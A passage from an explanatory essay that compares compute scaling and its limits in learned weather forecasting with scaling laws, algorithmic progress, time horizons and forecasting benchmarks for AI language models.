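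The two studies also disagree somewhat about how to use extra compute. Yu's team recommends more examples over larger networks, while in Subramanian's fits the best network size grows faster than the number of examples. The range of compute probably explains this difference too. Most of Yu's networks were still learning from weather they were processing for the first time. In Subramanian's larger runs the extra examples were repeats, which teach a network less, so adding weights helped relatively more.

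### Six hours ahead and ten days ahead

Both studies fitted their curves to errors six hours ahead, but people mostly use forecasts for days ahead. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) ran the same family of transformers out to 240 hours on weather from 2018 to 2022 and fitted a separate power law at each lead time.

More compute still reduced the error at every lead time, but a tenfold increase cut the ten-day error by a much smaller percentage than the six-hour error. The power-law exponent was furthest from zero at six hours and moved steadily towards zero as the lead time grew. The power law also fitted less well at longer lead times, and worst at around eight days.

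Some of this weakening was to be expected, because no amount of training stops errors in the starting state from growing, and as they approach their maximum, good and bad models become harder to tell apart. Training also contributes, because these networks learned only to predict the next six hours. Subramanian and colleagues found that using the final 5% of training for four-step forecasts lowered the errors over 36 hours at every training length they tried. Those gains came from changing the training objective rather than the scale, and part of the improvement came from smoothing the forecasts.

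Averages over all variables hide large differences between them. For most variables the error grew fastest in the first day, but for the heights of pressure levels its growth sped up until the middle of the ten-day period. For the north–south wind near the ground, the amount of training data no longer predicted the error well in forecasts more than about 180 hours ahead. Kiefer and colleagues suggest giving some variables more weight and including longer forecasts in training. A developer who used the curve for six-hour forecasts to decide whether a larger model was worth building would overestimate how much it would improve forecasts a week ahead.

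### Adding more years

If the weather record is the limit, developers need more weather data to train on. The record grows by only one year each year, while computing power has grown exponentially. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten leading learned models, all of which trained mainly on ERA5, using 37 to 42 years of it.

The simplest way to extend the training data is to use older weather. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues started the ERA5 training data in 1959 instead of 1979 and used hourly instead of six-hourly data. They also made the core of the network a third wider and a third deeper, which gives it roughly 2.4 times as many weights. So much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the gain over WeatherNext 2 came from the extra years.

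ECMWF did the opposite when it added the ocean to AIFS. The ocean reanalysis only goes back to 1993, so the first phase of training had to start then instead of in 1979. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), losing those 14 years had a negligible effect on the forecasts. A network may learn less from older years because fewer satellites were observing the weather, so the analyses are less accurate. It's also possible that a network of this size (253 million weights in the atmosphere-only version) doesn't need the extra data. Either way, the result suggests that adding decades before 1979, when observations were even sparser, wouldn't help much.

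WeatherNext 3 also showed signs of overfitting, the problem that stopped Subramanian's largest runs. A network learns how far to spread its ensemble members from its errors on training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather, so its ensembles come out too confident. Google's team used dropout to correct for this. The members of an ensemble shared the same switched-off units during training but each had its own during forecasts, which widened the spread. Rasp and colleagues found this important for a larger network.

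### Finer data, raw observations and simulated weather

A finer reanalysis would add detail to each map but not more days of data. WeatherNext 3 predicts surface weather on a grid of about 10 km, using operational analyses that start only in 2016. Its surface forecasts were better than WeatherNext 2's even when researchers compared the two on a coarser set of points, but the margin was smaller, so the finer grid accounts for part of the gain and a better model for the rest.

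High-resolution simulation data covers even fewer years. *HiRO-ACE* (2025) describes a learned climate model trained on ten years of output from a 3 km physics-based model. Training on those ten years alone made its climate much less accurate and raised its errors in average rainfall by nearly 50%. Training first on 44 years of ERA5 fixed most of this, and starting with output from a coarser climate model worked nearly as well.

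Raw observations hold far more information than ERA5 uses, but the best instruments are recent. The forecasting part of *FuXiWeather2* (2026) trained on 37 years of ERA5, while the part that estimates current weather from satellite data had only records from 2018 to 2022, so the team added simulated observations. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that models using only observations still lag significantly behind operational physics-based forecasts, despite GraphDOP's good results near the ground. Adding observations to a reanalysis has worked better so far. The largest upper-air gains in WeatherNext 3 were in humidity, and Rasp and colleagues link these gains to its satellite images.

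Simulated weather has no such limit on quantity, because a climate model can generate as many years as the available computing power allows. Networks can learn from these years first and then adapt to real weather, which is called fine-tuning. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) did this with 10,000 simulated years, for forecasts several weeks ahead. A network trained only on ERA5 overfitted, while an identical network that learned from the simulation first, and then adjusted only some of its weights to ERA5, had a lower error on new weather. For ordinary forecasts, *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that its model, Aurora, became more accurate when climate simulations and other weather datasets were added to its training, and that its error fell steadily as the network grew.

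However, networks trained on simulations also learn the simulations' errors. *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this on El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, in an idealised setting where the researchers could choose the length of the record. They scored how well a network reproduced the main patterns of variation, with 1 as a perfect match. A network trained on 60 years of data from the target climate scored 0.88, about the same as the data themselves. One trained only on climate simulations scored 0.59 because of the simulations' errors. With only five years of data, a network partly copied its training examples, yet some standard scores still looked acceptable.

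Extra data from simulations therefore helps most when a network would otherwise overfit, and it still has to be corrected against the real record. Subramanian and colleagues propose adding other Earth-science datasets to ERA5 and measuring the scaling curves again, which would test whether the flattening at 0.005 comes from a shortage of data. They would also need to check the gain in ten-day forecasts, where extra compute has helped least.

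## How AI models gain from compute and from better methods

The largest learned weather models probably ran short of data. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, which is far more plentiful than weather data. Developers could therefore follow language models' scaling laws over many more orders of magnitude. They also improved their methods over the same years, so the gains from compute are as hard to separate from the gains from better methods as they are in weather forecasting.

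### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes and found that their prediction error, called the loss, fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. The exponent was about 0.09 for the amount of text and 0.08 for the number of weights. In his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from these exponents that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much text, 8,000 times as many weights and a million times as much compute.

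Kaplan's team also worked out how to split a compute budget C between a larger network and more text:

network size ∝ C^0.73, amount of text ∝ C^0.27

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann arrived at a different split, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model the team trained with it:

network size ∝ C^0.5, amount of text ∝ C^0.5

If a developer has 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a network 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, both grow tenfold. For learned weather models, Subramanian and colleagues found exponents of 0.58 and 0.43, closer to Hoffmann's (0.5 for both) than to Kaplan's (0.73 and 0.27).

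Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that later researchers traced Kaplan's result to small networks, an incomplete count of the weights and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two rules for splitting compute work about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the gap between them grows at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, using the better split was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

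The exponent for compute has also changed, with newer fits giving about 0.09 to 0.15 after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the removable loss by 21%. That is close to the 22% cut in RMSE for learned weather models and well above the 8% that Thompson and colleagues' power law gives for US temperature forecasts.

### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

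These laws have held up well. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports that they also hold for new network designs and number formats, and that returns still diminish. But the laws describe only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and developers now use much of their compute elsewhere.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The trained model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute per use. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows that its accuracy on a mathematics exam for strong high-school students rises in a nearly straight line as either training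 compute or run-time compute grows exponentially.

Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) summarises Ord's estimate that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. Ord also finds that most of the gains from reasoning came from the extra compute used at run time.

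Even so, progress sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark scores into a single Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An Epoch AI newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute.

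Ord suggests that long-run progress may follow a stack of S-shaped curves, in which a new way to use compute takes over when an old one runs out. Weather forecasting has improved in a similar way, as better use of satellite data, ensembles and then learned models each added gains while others slowed. Nobody planned when those improvements would come, and Ord warns that AI developers can't count on the next improvement arriving in time.

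### How fast compute grows and who pays for it

AI training compute has grown much faster than weather computing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that compute for large training runs was growing by a factor of about 4 a year. It now estimates that compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

| What grew | Growth per year | Years per tenfold increase |
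|---|---|---|
| US weather computing, 1972–2017 | 1.51 times | 5.6 |
| Frontier training compute, 2024 estimate | 4 times | 1.7 |
| Frontier training compute, 2026 estimate | 5 times | 1.4 |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 5.8 |

NOAA's computing capacity grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 45 years. At the current pace, AI training compute would grow that much in under 12 years.

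The last two rows show how developers pay for the growth in compute. Their product is 5.2, which is close to that growth. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips supplied about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets supplied the rest. Weather centres relied mainly on cheaper computing because governments did not triple the centres' budgets every year. If AI developers froze their budgets, their training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the rate at which US weather computing grew.

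Compute budgets are still rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

These companies have grown faster than the chip industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the operating supply at the end of 2025. If their share is 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's supply triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply.

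Maintaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even without that, it does not expect progress to stop, because a constant budget would still add new and better chips to the existing stock for years.

Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better methods appear during the run. On current trends, leading models will reach that length around 2027.

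The case for continued growth rests mostly on revenue. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects training clusters that cost over $100 billion by 2030, and argues that AI companies' revenues would match such investments if they kept growing at recent rates. Weather centres have never been able to fund their growth this way, because their forecasts are worth billions of dollars to the public but don't bring in the money for the next computer.

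### Whether the returns are poor

Ord calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". OpenAI used about 5,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and at Kaplan's exponent, this increase lowers the loss by 35%. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern, because they reduce the compute needed at each level of quality by a constant factor, while each further step in quality still requires multiplying the compute.

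The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. At Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much compute. This is a 5% reduction in the loss, but it multiplies the probability that the model gives to a 100-piece passage by e^10, or about 22,000. Neither number measures how much more useful the model is.

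Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than the technical measures, and says developers were right to be impressed for this reason. They saw that a large company could afford even a thousandfold increase in cost and that it could still pay off. The disagreement is about how much faster value grows. In the discussion thread, Ben West cites OpenAI's argument that its compute and revenue have both tripled each year, so the growing costs pay for themselves. Ord doubts that compute caused the revenue. If it did, revenue would have stayed exactly proportional to compute (an exponent of 1.0) even as training methods and the market changed. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

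Ord has the stronger argument, because the fact that two series triple together is not evidence that one caused the other, just as the rise in NOAA's computing capacity and the fall in temperature errors were not. But his own prediction, made in February 2026, was modest. He expected compute scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as before, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

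In July 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared what people and AI agents could achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR estimated that agents achieved more than people only on budgets up to somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The result covers one task and the agents available then.

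### Measuring ability in hours or in points

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. ECMWF's headline score also expresses skill as a length of time. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

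An AI task horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, while training compute grows by a factor of 5. The horizon therefore grows about 5.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, for example from six hours to 33. Weather forecasts gained half a day for the same increase, which would extend a six-day forecast to six and a half days. Like the half-day, the figure of 5.5 is a ratio between two trends, and it includes the effects of better methods and run-time compute.

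The units differ in this way because errors behave differently. Halving the starting error of a weather forecast adds about a day, whether the forecast was good for three days or ten. For AI agents, Ord proposed a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The length it can manage half the time is then

horizon = ln 2 / failure rate per minute

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. A failure rate of 1% a minute gives a horizon of 69 minutes, and 0.5% gives 139. Steady small improvements in reliability therefore produce exponential growth in the horizon. Gus Hamilton later showed that the failure rate falls over the course of longer tasks. As a result, his estimate of the task length a model can complete 99% of the time differs from METR's by a factor of 20.

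Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale has units of equal size. The time horizon seems to rise explosively and ECI steadily, but the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of ability, the seven-hour gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, that gain is 1.3, compared with 14 from one second to five hours.

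ECI's units also depend on Epoch AI's assumption that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty. Lewis points out that other curves could fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. The ranking of models would hardly change, but claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the spacing.

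*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked the spacing of METR's time-horizon scale using 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI models, difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The horizons are also uncertain, though the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra's figure of 12 hours has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

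Because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, its growth must eventually flatten, even if the models' ability keeps improving. In an older forecast, the policy research centre CSET expected a model with a computing budget of $100 million to solve about 75% of the problems in a programming test, a $1 billion model 80% and a $1 trillion model 90%. Actual scores had already passed 90% when CSET published the forecast, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

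Weather forecasters have the same problem with degrees and days, but their measures are easier to compare over time than AI benchmarks are. A day of lead time meant the same thing in 1980 as in 2020, and practice doesn't make the weather an easier test. AI models get close to the maximum score on benchmarks within a few years, and developers train them on similar problems.

The measures also cover some kinds of work better than others. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Also in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work,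 and none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Similarly, in weather forecasting, a higher score for pressure patterns 5 km up may do little to improve a forecast of rain in a valley.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less. The simplest approach is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast the compute falls. Other researchers fit one statistical model to ability, compute and release date. Epoch AI's newsletter collects several results, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a similar analysis.

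| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | |

The newsletter's own best guess is that better methods bring a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute grows fivefold a year, better methods would account for 41% of the growth in "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) if they bring a threefold gain, and 59% if they bring a tenfold gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a cautious total of about tenfold a year.

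The estimates vary so much because they rest on few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed similarly. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Many developers also don't publish their training compute. Statistical models fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make one of the estimates up to nine times lower.

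Some of the measured progress doesn't come from better algorithms. Developers have put great effort into improving training data, which, according to the newsletter, may account for most of the gain. They also train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. GraphCast's training compute similarly excludes the compute used to produce ERA5.

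*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth left over after accounting for labour and machines. That remainder includes anything the researcher failed to measure. The weather estimates have less of this problem because ECMWF can draw on frozen systems and trials of each upgrade, whereas AI developers can't retrain a GPT-4-sized model with 2018 methods just for comparison. Weather researchers' estimates of the share of the northern gain that came from observations differ by about 10 percentage points, while credible estimates of AI progress from better methods differ by a factor of 20.

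### New methods that pay off at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. AI researchers have the advantage that they can switch single methods on and off in small networks, which takes little compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements in this way, starting from 2012, when the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one piece at a time. In small networks, most single improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7.

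The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. This happens when two designs have different exponents. If the loss falls as C^(−b) for the old design and as C^(−d) for the new one, the advantage of the new design grows as

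C^(1 − b/d)

If b is three quarters of d, the advantage grows as C^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. A researcher who measured only the total would see efficiency improve every year, even if nobody had invented a better method since the transformer.

At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
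|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's split | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. With training compute held at 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be about 20 times, less than the gain from hardware over the same period.

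This comes close to an experiment that nobody has run for weather, which would test both old and new methods on both old and new compute budgets. But the large-budget results are extrapolations. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. Subramanian and colleagues extended their line for weather by less than two, and their largest network did much worse than predicted. The study also leaves out progress after 2023, including reinforcement learning. Still, actual training runs support the basic finding that the transformer's lead grows with scale.

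*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some methods help at any scale but the most important ones tend to need a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another example of a method that depends on scale, mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant 2x gain from these networks, but two studies found gains of 7x and 20x at large scale, and the gains grew with compute.

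In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight high-end GPUs. This seems to conflict with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, but they measured the compute at which a method becomes useful, while Barnett measured the compute needed to invent it. A method invented on a small machine can bring its main benefit on a large one, as the semi-implicit and incremental methods did for weather models.

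*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. With fixed budgets, they might look for and find other methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software and compute grew together in the past, so estimates of what research alone achieves may include gains that required more compute.

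Whether the gains from better methods depend on compute matters most if budgets stop growing. Suppose methods improve threefold a year regardless of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute rises tenfold in about 10 months. If budgets are frozen and chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the same rise takes about 18 months. It would take longer if the gains from better methods depend on scale, because those gains would slow too.

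### Many forecasts and many answers

A language model can use run-time compute much as ensemble forecasting does, by answering the same question 50 times with some randomness in its choice of words. These attempts can run in parallel, like ensemble members, while a long chain of reasoning has to run in sequence, like a single forecast.

The benefits differ because of how people combine the results. Forecasters can average 50 temperature maps, which cuts the error by up to 29%, and more members add little after that. Averaging 50 proofs makes no sense, but a computer can check them one at a time. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and a checker recognises a correct solution, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

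1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Repeated tries can improve results far more than any ensemble mean can, but the gain shrinks when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 10% of the time each and can never solve the others. Its average success rate on a single try is 5%. Fifty tries would solve just under half of the set, and a thousand would solve no more than half.

Without a checker, the usual method is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This works if the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting over many samples will almost certainly select it. Weather ensembles have the same weakness, since members that share a fault in the model all err in the same direction. Forecasters reduce it by varying the physics or the network between members, but samples from one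 language model share all of its training.

Developers pay for a pretraining run once and spread the cost over every later use, but they pay for run-time compute, such as 50 attempts at an answer, again with every question. Ord suggests that the dollar cost of the tasks agents can complete may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks, though he calls the evidence weak. Demand for run-time compute is already changing what the industry builds. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

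## Which limits carry over to AI capabilities

Four things limit weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, the record of past weather is finite, a score such as the anomaly correlation can't rise above 100%, and each further gain takes more computing power than the last. AI developers face a version of each. But unlike forecasters, AI models do many kinds of work, so a limit that is severe for one task may hardly matter for another.

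### Chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what chaos would mean for an AI with unlimited thinking power. Such an AI could be barely better than people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard even for the AI to do well. They argue that long-range prediction of a chaotic system falls into the second group. As in Lorenz's 1963 argument, more accurate measurements extend the forecast only logarithmically, and quantum physics rules out a perfect measurement.

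Pinball shows how strong the effect is. According to AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, because 5^12 is about 244 million. The range again depends on a logarithm:

number of bounces = log₅(disk size / starting error)

The disks in this example are about 2.4 cm wide. A player who can place the ball to within 0.1 mm can predict three bounces. A machine a million times more precise, accurate to about the width of an atom, can predict about 12. More thinking doesn't help either of them, because the rules are simple geometry.

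Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence is useless. The long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems remain predictable, though in other chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator has to predict how they will react. This suggestion is the weakest part of their argument because, as a reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied, people already manipulate one another all the time without superhuman powers of prediction.

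Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is far more optimistic about what AI can do. But in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he grants that chaotic systems will stay hard to predict even for very strong AI. He expects diminishing returns to intelligence because slow experiments, missing data and other factors limit progress. He thinks intelligence can get around most of these obstacles over time, but not around physical laws. He writes that the biggest advances in biology have come from a few general tools for measuring cells or changing them precisely.

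Much of the gain in Southern Hemisphere weather forecasting similarly came from satellites. Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts could reach a limit of about 13 days, and that about three quarters of the remaining gain in range depends on better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state rather than a better model. An AI that only analysed today's observations better would therefore improve forecasts less than one that also helped people build better instruments.

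### Steering instead of predicting

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the argument from chaos. If chaos stopped an AI from planning, it would stop humans too, and humans plan successfully all the time. So chaos alone can't show how far an AI could surpass people.

Other replies explain why planning works anyway. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that an expert pinball player doesn't predict the whole game but keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. A comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that sensitivity to small disturbances also makes a system easy to steer, because a small push in the right place has a large effect.

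Steering a pinball is much easier than predicting its path. If a player could correct the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce, the error would grow only to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the player could keep correcting it for a thousand bounces. Predicting even 12 bounces in advance requires atomic precision, and each further bounce requires five times more. Data assimilation similarly corrects the forecaster's estimate of the weather, and has kept it close to the real atmosphere for decades, although no single forecast stays useful for more than a week or two.

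To steer a chaotic system, an agent must be able to observe it often and act on it, and forecasters can't act on the atmosphere. Another commenter noted that opponents who react faster can cancel an agent's interventions, and that the agent's control ends when it loses contact with the system. Chaos therefore limits AI most where someone needs a long-range prediction about something they can't influence. Most work doesn't require such predictions. For example, a programmer whose code fails a test can fix it and run the test again.

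### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and interest-rate decisions are closer to the weather, because a forecaster usually can't influence them and each happens only once. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such events are partly random and that people already forecast them about as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, particularly teams, on geopolitical events.

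The Brier score shows what a floor of this kind looks like. If an event's true probability is p, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of

p × (1 − p)

If the true probability is 60%, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.24. A forecaster who says 55% has an expected score of 0.2425, so a five-point error worsens the score by only 0.0025.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores by season:

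| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual bots have improved too. Nine of the ten professionals did better than every bot in spring 2026, but only four did in summer.

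As in a weather ensemble, a team of bots did better than its best member, and a few members brought most of the gain. In spring the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But a summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Most of the added bots were worse than the top ten, unlike the members of a weather ensemble, which are about equally good.

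Other tests put AI close to the best humans. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported earlier results in which superforecasters were ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

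ForecastBench is the weaker evidence, because it compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment makes superforecasts for clients, so it has an interest in the answer. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model could see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten those prices by 11 August 2026, and 442 had done worse.

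Market prices aren't the best possible forecast, though. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, superforecasters had a better Brier score on the day before the election (0.086) than the betting market Polymarket (0.101), according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The scores count Alaska, which was still undecided, as a Democratic win, but the superforecasters led either way. Sixteen races in one election are a small sample, especially since polling errors tend to run in the same direction in many states.

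Small leads take many questions to detect. In the example above, the forecaster who says 60% leads by 0.0025 per question on average, but luck typically moves the difference by about 0.05 on any one question, so the lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,500 questions. In a contest of 99 questions, as in Metaculus's spring tournament, a forecaster would have to be off by about 20 percentage points every time on near-even questions for the difference to stand out. Metaculus uses a different score, so the 20-point figure is only a rough guide.

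The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they would look the same if the bots were about to overtake the professionals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, since no test has yet shown AI clearly ahead of a current team of professionals. But there is some reason to expect further gains. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) lists flaws in the bots that look fixable, such as failing to read some web pages. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while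 the models behind them keep improving, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

### The floor under a language model's loss

Language models have a floor of their own. Their loss, the average of −ln p, is the sum of a fixed part and a power law in training compute C:

L = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

The fixed part, L∞, is the irreducible loss. It remains because a sentence can continue in many ways, and no one can know which the writer will choose. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind estimated this loss at about 1.69 for its training text. At that level, even an ideal model would typically give the correct next piece of text a probability of only e^(−1.69), or about 18%.

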